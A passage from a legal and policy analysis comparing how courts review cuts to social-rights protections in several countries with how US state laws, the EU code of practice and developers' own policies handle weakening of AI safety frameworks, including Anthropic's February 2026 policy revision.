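The Procurador General, an independent official who advises the court, wanted a stricter approach. He argued that reducing unemployment could not justify the cuts, because the Committee requires states to justify them by reference to all the Covenant's rights. The judges replied that a restriction may promote a single other right, as long as it is suitable and proportionate. They read the Committee's phrase as only a reminder to consider the effects on the other rights. That reading is sensible, since hardly any policy promotes every right at once.

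Congress had also required a commission of legislators, officials, employers and union representatives to evaluate the law's results after two years. The government then had to propose amending or repealing any provision that had not created jobs. The judges relied on this safeguard when they considered the objection that the early gains were modest. Unemployment had fallen from 15.3 to 14.3 per cent in a year, but they acknowledged that other causes might explain the fall. A compulsory evaluation is a good substitute for an end date when a reform is meant to be permanent.

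The state has lost when it offered no serious reason for a cut. In 2000 the court struck down a law that reduced the contribution from better-off workers' health insurance to the subsidised scheme for people who cannot pay, because the government had no clear justification for the reduction. In 2002 it found no compelling justification for a decree that removed the parents of some members of the armed forces from the military health system. It left the rule in place but ordered that the parents could keep their cover unless they could join another scheme.

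In *Sentencia C-063/26* (2026), the Corte Constitucional reviewed a rule requiring family compensation funds, which pay benefits to employees' households from employers' contributions, to give a percentage of this money to the same subsidised health scheme. The court found that the law on the family benefit had changed from 1993 onwards, but held that the rule did not breach the ban on retrogression. So a change in how the state allocates social money does not automatically fail the test, even in a country where steps back are presumed unconstitutional.

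### Two recent rulings outside Colombia

Judges in Argentina and the Philippines have recently been less receptive to budget arguments than the Colombian court was in 2004. Argentina's Congress passed a law to strengthen basic services for people with disabilities. Schools, day centres and therapists serving them had complained that the state was not updating the rates it paid. President Javier Milei vetoed the law. His government argued that this and other opposition bills would cost more than 7 trillion pesos in 2025, with no identified source of funding. According to San Juan 8's *La Justicia declaró inválido el veto de Milei a la Emergencia*, a judge declared the veto invalid.

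The judge noted that the head of the cabinet had the power to reallocate the budget, so the government had ignored an available source of money. He also rejected the government's appeal to a "non-negotiable" fiscal balance, because a public policy may not contradict constitutional and treaty obligations, especially when its result is regressive. The ruling is unusual because the veto only stopped an improvement from becoming law. The veto is easier to describe as a step back if the rates had already fallen behind costs, as with the rent subsidy whose budget stayed the same while need grew.

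In December 2025 the Philippine Supreme Court unanimously voided the transfer of 60 billion pesos from PhilHealth, the public health insurer, to the national government. The government had ordered the transfer through a provision in the 2024 budget. BusinessWorld's *Affordable and accessible healthcare is a fundamental Constitutional right* (2026), an opinion column that welcomes the decision, reports that the court ordered the money returned. The government had argued that the right to health was too broad to implement easily. The court answered that affordable care for all is part of the right's core content, and that a ten-year timetable for universal health care did not permit the state to stray from it "even momentarily".

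According to the column, the judges relied on the minimum core and did not apply a retrogression test. This makes review stricter, since a state can hardly justify going below the core, but it also broadens the idea of the core. If an insurer held 60 billion pesos more than it needed, removing the money would not necessarily deprive any patient of basic care. A retrogression test would have required the government to prove this, which seems a more precise way to decide the case.

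### Latvia's pension cuts

In June 2009, with Latvia in a deep recession and dependent on an international loan, its parliament cut state pensions by 10 per cent, and by 70 per cent for pensioners who still worked. The cuts took effect in July and were due to last until the end of 2012.

The Constitutional Court ruled on them that December, in case 2009-43-01. It accepted that the state may adjust social rights in a recession and that protecting the budget is a legitimate aim, but found that the law violated the right to social security and the principle of legitimate expectations. Parliament had not carefully considered gentler alternatives, and it had not offered pensioners a softer transition or a plan to compensate them later. The government relied on its commitments to the lenders, but the court held that these could not by themselves justify restricting a fundamental right.

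The court ordered the deductions to stop by 1 February 2010 and gave parliament until 1 March to decide how to repay the money. Repayment could take until 1 July 2015. Someone with a pension of 200 lats a month would have lost 20 lats a month for seven months and would get 140 lats back, possibly more than five years later. A working pensioner on the same pension would get back 980 lats. If the deductions had run their full term, the first pensioner would have lost 840 lats.

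This is probably the most demanding ruling from the European debt crisis. The judges required a proper comparison of options in the first year of a severe emergency, a stage at which the Portuguese and Greek courts gave their governments the benefit of the doubt. They found that parliament had not made that comparison and left it to look for the money again, without identifying a better alternative themselves.

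### Greece's two rulings

The Greek Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, went from reviewing austerity cuts deferentially to reviewing them strictly within three years. In 2010, as a condition of its first bailout, Greece cut public employees' allowances and replaced the Christmas, Easter and summer bonuses of employees and pensioners with small flat payments. Those on higher incomes lost the bonuses altogether.

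In decision 668/2012, Greece's Council of State upheld the austerity cuts that the Athens Bar Association and others had challenged. The judges treated the cuts as part of a wider programme to rescue the public finances. They reviewed the government's choice of measures only for manifest error, so the state did not have to prove that it had looked for milder ones. They also did not require the cuts to be temporary, because the programme aimed to stabilise the public finances in the long term as well as to get through the immediate crisis.

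Greece cut pensions again in 2012. One law reduced total pensions above 1,000 euros a month by 5 to 20 per cent and abolished the remaining bonuses. In decision 2287/2015 the Council of State found these cuts unconstitutional because the government had no specific and scientifically documented study to support them. The court accepted that the government had needed to act quickly in 2010, when the country was close to default, but by 2012 the government had had about two years to prepare. The study had to show that the new cuts were suitable and necessary, taking into account earlier cuts, higher taxes and the other effects of the crisis on the same pensioners, and whether they could still live decently.

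The judges applied the ruling only from its publication on 10 June 2015, except that pensioners who had already gone to court could also claim for earlier years. This protected the budget, but it rewarded people who had the money or advice to sue before anyone knew the law was invalid.

### The European Committee of Social Rights on Greek pensions

The European Committee of Social Rights monitors the European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty roughly equivalent to the Covenant at the regional level. Trade unions and other organisations can complain to it without first going to a national court. In complaint 76/2012, a federation of Greek pensioners argued that the pension cuts breached the duty to raise social security progressively.

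The Committee decided the complaint in December 2012. It accepted that some restrictions, such as reducing bonuses for people with fairly high pensions, might be permissible on their own. But it found that together the restrictions would significantly lower many pensioners' living standards. It also found that, even allowing for the urgency, the government had not done the minimum research needed to understand the effect on vulnerable people. The government had not discussed the available studies with pensioners' organisations or properly examined whether other measures were possible.

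This test is closer to the one in General Comment 19 than any of the national tests are, because it covers alternatives, participation and cumulative effect together. It is less demanding than what the Greek judges required in 2015, though, since a government in a hurry could meet a minimum research requirement with a short but honest assessment. The Committee also cannot annul a law. Its finding went to the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of government representatives, and the cuts stayed in force.

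### The Strasbourg court on the Portuguese cut

The European Court of Human Rights reviews pension cuts under the right to property in Protocol No. 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Convention contains no general right to social security. The right to property does not guarantee a pension of any particular amount. But if national law provides a pension as of right, the pension counts as property, and the state must justify reducing it.

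One of the two Portuguese applicants, Lino Santos Januário, had a pension of 910.92 euros a month. The 2012 budget took 684.02 euros from each of his two extra payments, a total of 10.7 per cent of his pension for the year. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that these payments were his property. It then gave the state a wide margin of appreciation, which is even wider when a state allocates limited resources, and asked whether the government's choice was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". Finally, it asked whether he bore an excessive individual burden.

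Portugal won on every point. The judges took the size of the bailout as evidence of an exceptional crisis. The cut was due to last three years, left the monthly pension untouched and cost each applicant less than 11 per cent. A total loss of the means of subsistence would in principle have been a violation, but a reasonable reduction was not. The judges wrote that it was "not for the Court to decide" whether better alternatives existed, whereas the Portuguese judges had counted such alternatives against the government.

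The property right also requires any interference to be lawful. Portugal's Constitutional Court had declared this cut unconstitutional, but the European Court of Human Rights held that it was lawful because the Portuguese court had let it continue through 2012.

In May 2013, the same court had rejected a complaint about the first Greek cuts in *Koufaki and ADEDY v. Greece*, five months after the European Committee of Social Rights criticised the Greek pension cuts. Both bodies belong to the Council of Europe and reviewed overlapping measures. They reached different results partly because the court applied a property right, which protects an individual from losing too much, while the Committee applied the Charter, which obliges a state to improve a whole system. An international court that covers dozens of countries also has good reason to leave budgets to national judges. But a government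 should not present a win in Strasbourg as proof that it has satisfied the Covenant, because the Strasbourg court did not require the government to show that it had considered any alternative.

### What separates demanding from deferential review

The test a court states does not predict the outcome well by itself. Colombia's presumption sounds stricter than anything the Greek judges wrote, yet the Colombian government won in 2004 and the Greek government lost in 2015. The circumstances in the table explain the results better.

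| Ruling | Stage of the crisis | Earlier cuts | Did the state have to show prior study? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia, 2004 | Several years of high unemployment | Not an issue | Yes, and it did | Weaker dismissal protection upheld |
| Latvia, 2009 | First year | Not an issue | Yes, a careful look at alternatives | Annulled, with repayment by 2015 |
| Greece, 2012 | Cuts made in the first months | Not an obstacle | No | Cuts upheld |
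| European Committee of Social Rights, 2012 | Cuts made over about two years | Counted against the state | Yes, at least minimum research | Violation, but no power to annul |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2013 | First year of the loan programme | Counted in the state's favour | No | Complaint inadmissible |
| Greece, 2015 | Cuts made about two years in | Counted against the state | Yes, a detailed study | Unconstitutional, mostly for the future |

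Courts differ most clearly in whether they require governments to study cuts before making them. Judges who require a study can review a budget without claiming to know more economics than the finance ministry, because they only have to check whether the ministry compared its options. But a government can commission a study to support a decision it has already made. The Colombian judges reduced this risk by examining the parliamentary debates, including the minority reports, as well as the government's own forecasts.

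Earlier cuts can count for or against a new one. The Portuguese, Greek and Charter bodies added repeated cuts together, because a second loss of 10 per cent hurts more when the first has already used up a household's savings. The Strasbourg judges observed that Portugal's earlier pay cuts had proved insufficient, which made the next cut look more necessary. Such a shortfall shows that the state still needs money, but not that it should take it from the same people again.

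The time since the emergency began mattered to the Greek court, as it had in Portugal, and the judges said so openly in 2015. Time is not the only factor, though, since Latvia's court expected a comparison of options within months of the emergency's start. The type of cut may explain part of the difference. Taking 70 per cent of a working person's pension is so severe that even a rushed parliament should notice and consider alternatives.

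Courts can more easily review cuts strictly when they have the power to limit the effects of their rulings, because they can find a violation without creating a shortfall in the current year's budget. The Portuguese and Greek courts both used this power. But if a government expects to keep the savings even when it loses, it has less reason to study the cuts properly beforehand. The Latvian solution seems better. The court gave the state five years to pay, so pensioners bore only the cost of the delay.

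### The objection about existing beneficiaries

A rule against retrogression protects people who already receive a benefit. Someone who never received a rent subsidy cannot complain that the state reduced it, though she may be poorer than those who did. In a 1995 pension case, Colombia's Constitutional Court quoted the Spanish jurist Luciano Parejo Alfonso, who observed that in years of growth states create social institutions that they can hardly maintain in a crisis. If judges protect whatever benefits existed when the money ran out, the burden falls on people who had not yet received them.

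Colombian law has a version of this imbalance. In ruling C-493 of 2015, the Corte Constitucional presumed that cutbacks are unconstitutional but that measures gradually expanding a right are correct. If a government extended health cover to half of the uninsured, a court would therefore presume the measure correct, even if the other half challenged it. If the government later withdrew cover from some of the people it had included, the court would presume the withdrawal unconstitutional.

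A justification test, unlike a ban, lets the state defend a cut by showing that it helps people left out of the existing protection. In the 2004 case, the judges asked how far Colombia could reduce the protection of people with jobs to help people without them, and accepted that helping the unemployed was an imperative aim. In the 2026 case, the state could use part of a benefit for employees' households to pay for the health care of people outside the contributory system. The test can also protect the poorer group directly, as it did in 2000, when Congress tried to reduce what better-off workers paid towards the subsidised scheme.

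That reply works less well for courts that only look at what the claimant lost. Under a right to property or a principle of legitimate expectations, courts protect a generous pension because its owner relied on it, and they consider the people who would have gained from the cut only as part of a general public interest. The Latvian ruling has the same drawback, since the state had to repay every pensioner, whatever their income, from a budget that also paid for hospitals and schools.

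Part of the objection remains even under the Covenant. People who never had a benefit must rely on the state's duty to make progress, which judges usually review less strictly. They can still win, as *Grootboom* shows, but they have to prove that a policy is unreasonable, whereas existing recipients only have to show a loss before the state has to justify it.

A study of the alternatives can correct some of this if it covers people outside the scheme as well as those inside it. A ministry that wants to move money from 100,000 rent subsidies to homeless families should be able to say how many families it would house and how much each tenant would lose. Those figures let the court consider both groups, and a ministry that cannot provide them gives the judges little reason to believe that the homeless would have received the money.

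## Existing rules on explaining changes to AI safety commitments

A safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer says which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon until outside testers have failed to get past the model's safeguards. Developers first wrote these documents voluntarily. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar commitments. Companies still decide most of what their frameworks say, so they can also change them.

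Under the Covenant, a state that lowers existing protection must give its reasons, and a committee or court decides whether they are good enough. Most of the rules for AI developers also require reasons, but give nobody the power to reject them.

### California's duty to publish a justification

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes it as the first state law to target large generative AI systems directly with safety and transparency requirements. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote its framework in February 2026.

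Under the Act, a company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The duty covers improvements as well as weaker rules, so nobody has to prove that the company weakened its rules, or that it did so deliberately. This avoids two of the hardest questions in the Covenant test. But the company doesn't have to disclose that a change weakens anything, and because the Act doesn't define "material", the company is the first to judge whether it owes an explanation.

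A company can also explain a change after making it. It could change its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new rules on 10 March and publish its reasons on 31 March. The state's Attorney General might object that the company had to follow the published framework until it published another one. That argument seems sound, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes, but the Act has no explicit provision for the period between a change and its publication.

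The Act sets no conditions for the justification like those in General Comment 19. A company does not have to show that it considered alternatives, consulted anyone or measured the effect on risk. The Act could still be read more strictly, because "justification" suggests more than "explanation", and the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a company fails to publish "a compliant document". A single sentence announcing that the company had updated its approach might not count as a compliant document.

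Other parts of the Act favour the narrower reading. The legislature recorded its intent "to create more transparency" and left safety to depend partly on developers taking due care. It also shifted the burden of proof for retaliation claims, but not for changes to frameworks. An employee who reports a danger and suffers retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to it, and the company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A court might therefore reject an empty justification for changing a framework, but it would have little basis for rejecting a bad one.

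The Act does prohibit a company from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company drops a test and says the test didn't work, while its own records show that it did, the Attorney General could sue. If the company honestly says the test took too long, there are probably no grounds to sue.

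Outsiders would rarely know which of these had happened. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the Attorney General, so they are the most likely source of evidence that a published reason is false.

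Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at 1 million dollars per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company the Act covers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's Act, unlike those of New York and Illinois, does not expressly bar private lawsuits, but the private suits it clearly authorises are by employees who suffer retaliation.

### Rewriting a promise instead of breaking it

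SB 53 also penalises a company for failing to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer has promised outside experts 30 days to test each new model. A competitor announces a launch, and the developer wants to release its model after ten days.

If the company does so while the promise stands, it violates the Act. If it first changes the promise to "a period that the company considers adequate", the release complies with the framework. The company then has to publish the new wording and a justification, which could be that its competitor was about to launch. Breaking the promise could cost the company 1 million dollars, whereas rewriting it only requires publishing a web page and might bring some bad press.

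There are good reasons to let companies rewrite their frameworks easily. Tests become obsolete as models improve, and a company that could never drop one would avoid making specific promises. Publishing the reasons for a change also has some effect, since customers, journalists and the company's own staff can object to a poor reason. But this works much better when the change is easy to understand, and few people outside the field could judge whether a new threshold for biological risk is weaker than the one it replaced.

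### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 and an amended version, which closely follows California's, on 27 March 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

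The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the California duty almost word for word, including the 30 days. But it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which makes a later retreat easier to spot. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish yearly reports from 2028 and can recommend amendments to the law. The text of the duty sets no standard for a justification, but the Act includes a section on rulemaking authority, so officials may be able to specify what one must contain.

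Under New York's RAISE Act, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Senate Bill 315, in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and justify changes to it begin on 1 January 2028. Both duties follow California's wording almost exactly, and the penalties match New York's. The main addition is that each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, also from 2028.

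Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's audit requirement the most significant difference between the Illinois, California and New York laws. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee amended SB 53 to require audits from 2030, which would have given the small auditing industry time to grow, but the final Act left out the requirement. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final version omits it too. In both states a company only has to describe how it uses outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment".

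The Illinois rules on auditors are fairly strict. Auditors must have access to technical expertise in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can't make payment depend on the result, and it must let auditors see unredacted documents, though it can require them to read these on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. One weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor each year, which gives a firm that wants the next contract a reason to be lenient.

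An audit would catch some failures to explain a change, because the auditor checks compliance with every duty in the framework section of the Act, including the duty to publish a justification. If the developer in the example cut its testing period and never explained why, the auditor should report it. If the developer published a reason, it has met that duty, and the Act does not require the auditor to assess whether the reason was convincing.

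The auditor must also explain any "material deviations" from the Act's requirements and the rationale for them. This covers only departures from the rules in force, not the company's reasons for changing its framework. Once the company has changed the framework to allow ten days of testing, testing for ten days is not a deviation. The auditor's assessment of internal controls may reveal more, because it must cover whether senior staff have real authority over safety. It could show, for example, that the person responsible for the framework had opposed the change. The auditor can only report such findings and make recommendations.

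### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains a chapter that developers can sign to help show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways.

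A signatory that updates its framework must include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". Within five business days of confirming the update, it must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, unredacted access to the new version. In California, by contrast, the public may wait 30 days for a partly redacted version.

As in the American states, the stated reason doesn't have to meet any standard. But signatories must keep the framework itself "at least state-of-the-art", however good their reasons for updating it. If experts agree that a certain kind of model needs 30 days of outside testing, the developer in the example would fall short with ten, whatever reason it gave.

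The Code leaves some room for cheaper methods. Its introductory clauses allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, and encourage alternatives if the developer can "demonstrate equal or superior safety or security outcomes". A developer that replaced part of the outside testing with faster automated tests could rely on these clauses. Because the developer must demonstrate those outcomes, the Code comes closer to imposing a burden of proof than the three state laws' provisions on changing a framework do.

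Signatories also have to reassess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think it no longer works or they aren't following it. They must check whether the framework suits the risks expected over the next year, record each time they failed to follow it and why, and plan remedies where the failures could recur. A serious incident with a similar model elsewhere can require an early reassessment.

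No one has to approve an update before it takes effect, but the Commission can act afterwards under the AI Act if it thinks the developer no longer controls the risks properly. Its powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because these powers are so new, it is unclear how strictly the Commission will interpret "state-of-the-art".

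The Code's standard resembles the minimum core more than the rule against retrogression, since it sets the same level for every developer regardless of what each promised before. A developer that had gone well beyond the state of the art could drop back to it and explain the change in one line. A standard tied to the best available methods can also become disputed if every company relaxes its rules at once, although the best known method is still the best known if companies stop using it.

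| Rule | Status in October 2026 | When the reason is due | Standard the reason must meet | Who can reject the change | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Published within 30 days | None, but it must not be false or misleading | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published within 30 days | The same | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
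| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework duties and audits from January 2028 | Published within 30 days | The same; an auditor checks compliance | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | In use; enforcement powers since August 2026 | In the changelog; AI Office sees the framework within five business days | None, but the framework must be state-of-the-art | The Commission, indirectly and afterwards | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

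### What developers require of themselves

SB 53 and the EU Code both require a company's framework to describe how it will be updated, but they let the company decide who must approve an update. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated safety officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also promised to publish each new version, with a list of changes, before it took effect. This was stricter on timing than California's later rule. But everyone with a say in the decision was part of Anthropic's own governance, and Anthropic could change the approval procedure through the same process.

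OpenAI went further in one respect in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which stated in advance that OpenAI might lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the other developer.

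Those conditions are more demanding than anything in SB 53, and they would rule out the excuse that a competitor was about to launch. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. Using the clause may not trigger California's duty to publish a justification, because a company that lowers its safeguards under a rule already in its framework hasn't modified the framework. The public could then rely only on OpenAI's promise to announce the adjustment. Axios, a news site, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not survive in this form.

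### Evaluators and auditors from outside

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, as the news agency ANI reported. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

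An auditor normally examines what a company has already done, while an evaluator working inside the company might learn about a weaker rule while managers are still drafting it. None of the laws guarantees that outsiders can see a proposed change at that stage. A company that voluntarily admits evaluators decides what they may read and whom they may tell, unless it gives up that control in a binding agreement.

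A veto would be the strongest power to give them, and the hardest to get a company to accept. A right to see each draft amendment and publish an objection would be easier to agree on. In the example, the public could then compare the company's justification with an expert's view of the ten-day testing period, and the Attorney General might have evidence of whether that justification was honest.

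## Applying the test to a weakened AI safety commitment

Most rules on AI safety frameworks require a developer to publish its reasons for a change, but give nobody the power to reject those reasons. The Covenant test would add that power, along with a list of what the reasons must show. A limited web search found no proposal to apply the test to AI developers, so the analysis below is this reference's own.

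The closest precedent is NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), which criticises Google's February 2025 change to its AI principles. Google had promised not to build technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It now promised only due diligence to align its work with those principles, user goals and social responsibility. This comparison of the old and new wording is the first step of the retrogression test, which would then have required Google to justify the change.

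### Why a company would owe a justification

Colombia's Constitutional Court applies strict scrutiny to cutbacks because a state has a duty to make progress on social rights, and a cutback contradicts that duty. An AI developer has no such duty. Until recently it didn't have to publish a safety framework, and it could have promised much less. The Covenant's reasoning therefore doesn't explain why a company should have to justify weakening a commitment.

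Portugal's principle of legitimate expectations provides a better reason. A public commitment affects what other people do. Researchers may join a company because they believe it will stop if its models become too dangerous, and legislators may see less need for a strict law. The company benefits from their trust, so it seems fair to make it explain why it is withdrawing the commitment.

Reliance also limits how far the test should reach. People can reasonably rely more on "we will not release" than on "we aim to", and less on a promise that came with a published exception.

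### The baseline and the trigger

When a developer that promised outside experts 30 days to test each new model wants to allow only 10, the published promise is the obvious baseline for measuring the cut. If the company had been giving the experts only 15 days, a baseline of actual practice would make the cut look like five days instead of 20, and the company would gain from having broken its promise.

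Companies sometimes fall short of their written commitments. The newsletter modelrepublic, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days while the company pointed to the evaluation of an earlier one. Google said additional evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. Whether a company broke its commitment in such a case is a separate question from whether it may weaken that commitment.

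If the developer had publicly reported giving experts 45 days each time, rather than the 30 it promised, people might have come to rely on the longer period too. But if it had to go through the whole test to return to 30 days, it would have a reason never to exceed its written promise, so a short public explanation should be enough.

The test would apply to any new version of a framework that removes or weakens a commitment. Whether the company acted deliberately, a difficult question under the Covenant, would hardly matter, because its leaders approve each version. A version with both improvements and retreats is harder to classify. As with the Argentine insurance law, the answer depends on whether one compares single entitlements or whole schemes. Comparing each commitment separately seems safer, because a company could otherwise offset a removed promise by adding a new report. It could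 still cite the report to justify the change.

### Competition in the place of scarce resources

The argument for putting the burden of proof on the party with the evidence is stronger for AI developers than for states. A household whose rent subsidy falls can at least produce its bank statements, but someone outside an AI company can't see its test results, security plans or estimates of what a safeguard costs, and may never learn that a risk existed. The compromise suggested for the UN Committee would work here as well. The company would have to persuade the reviewer on matters of fact, and the reviewer would defer more to the company on matters of judgement.

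Governments usually justify cuts by a lack of money, whereas developers are more likely to cite a competitor. On the looser reading of necessity, the developer could argue that a rival is about to launch and that ten days of testing is a proportionate response to the commercial pressure. On the stricter reading, commercial pressure counts only insofar as it affects what the commitment protects. The developer would have to show that the rival's model is about to appear, that its safeguards are weaker, that customers would switch to it, and that their switching would do more harm than the dangers that 20 more days of testing might uncover.

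Each step is a forecast, but a reviewer can examine it and can also ask what else the developer tried. Just as a state that says it lacks money has to consider raising taxes, a developer that says it lacks time should have to consider hiring twice as many testers, releasing the model only to trusted customers, or leaving out the riskiest feature.

Competitive pressure differs from scarcity because companies create it for one another. Cutting food aid doesn't worsen a drought, but if one developer shortens its testing because of a rival, the rival can cite that decision to shorten its own. A reviewer therefore has to count the effect on other companies as one of the harms of the change.

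### Conditions that carry over badly

- **Non-discrimination.** Under the Covenant this condition stops a government from making one group bear most of a cut. A safety framework mainly concerns disasters that could affect almost anyone. Some people would be more exposed, such as those in countries with weak defences against cyberattacks, but a developer could rarely predict how the harm would fall. It seems better to leave the condition out than to have companies fill in a form about it.

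- **Participation.** Tenants' groups can attend a meeting about rents, but nobody can assemble everyone whom a dangerous model might harm. A developer could instead publish a draft and invite comments from its staff, outside testers and the public.

- **Maximum available resources.** A state has undertaken to use all its available resources for the Covenant's rights. A company has made no such promise about safety, so the reviewer could ask only whether it made a serious effort to keep the commitment.

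- **The Covenant's rights as a whole.** A government may defend a rent cut by showing that it kept clinics open. If a developer could similarly point to the diseases its models might help cure, it could justify almost anything. The comparison should cover only the risk of severe harm to the public.

- **The minimum core.** Companies have no agreed essential level of safety. One candidate comes from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where developers promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all, if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds", according to ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). But the companies decide what the thresholds are, so they can also raise them. A safeguard that a company already uses is a more reliable floor because a reviewer can check whether it is still there.

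### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In that first version, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet the safety procedures for the next level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until the February 2026 change, required the company to use equivalent interim measures if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide at once. If those measures were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights, the numbers that make the model work. It would also pause training of equally or more capable models until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

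Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strictest measures, including security strong enough to stop theft by state-backed attackers, are now in the recommendations, which the company "cannot commit to following" on its own.

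Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead in developing a "highly capable" model, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress into one. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can show they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case it would delay until its own protection was as good as theirs. It also promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

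The new version adds a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also adds public Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it is going ahead.

Anthropic also dropped a threshold that it was struggling to show its models hadn't reached. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later a new version removed both the threshold and the duty. The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove a motive,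 since work on the new version had begun about a year earlier.

### The company's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said three problems had together made the old policy unworkable. First, tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was dangerous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial had not settled whether they would help somebody make a weapon. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in growth. Third, the company could not meet the highest safeguards alone, and it cited a study by RAND, a research institute, which found that the strongest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

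In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

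Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, gave a longer defence in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he wrote that the change was mainly meant to correct design flaws. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without something close to a pause. Staff therefore felt "enormous" pressure to conclude that a model was not dangerous, because any other conclusion could badly damage the company. Karnofsky did not think staff had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

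### The critics

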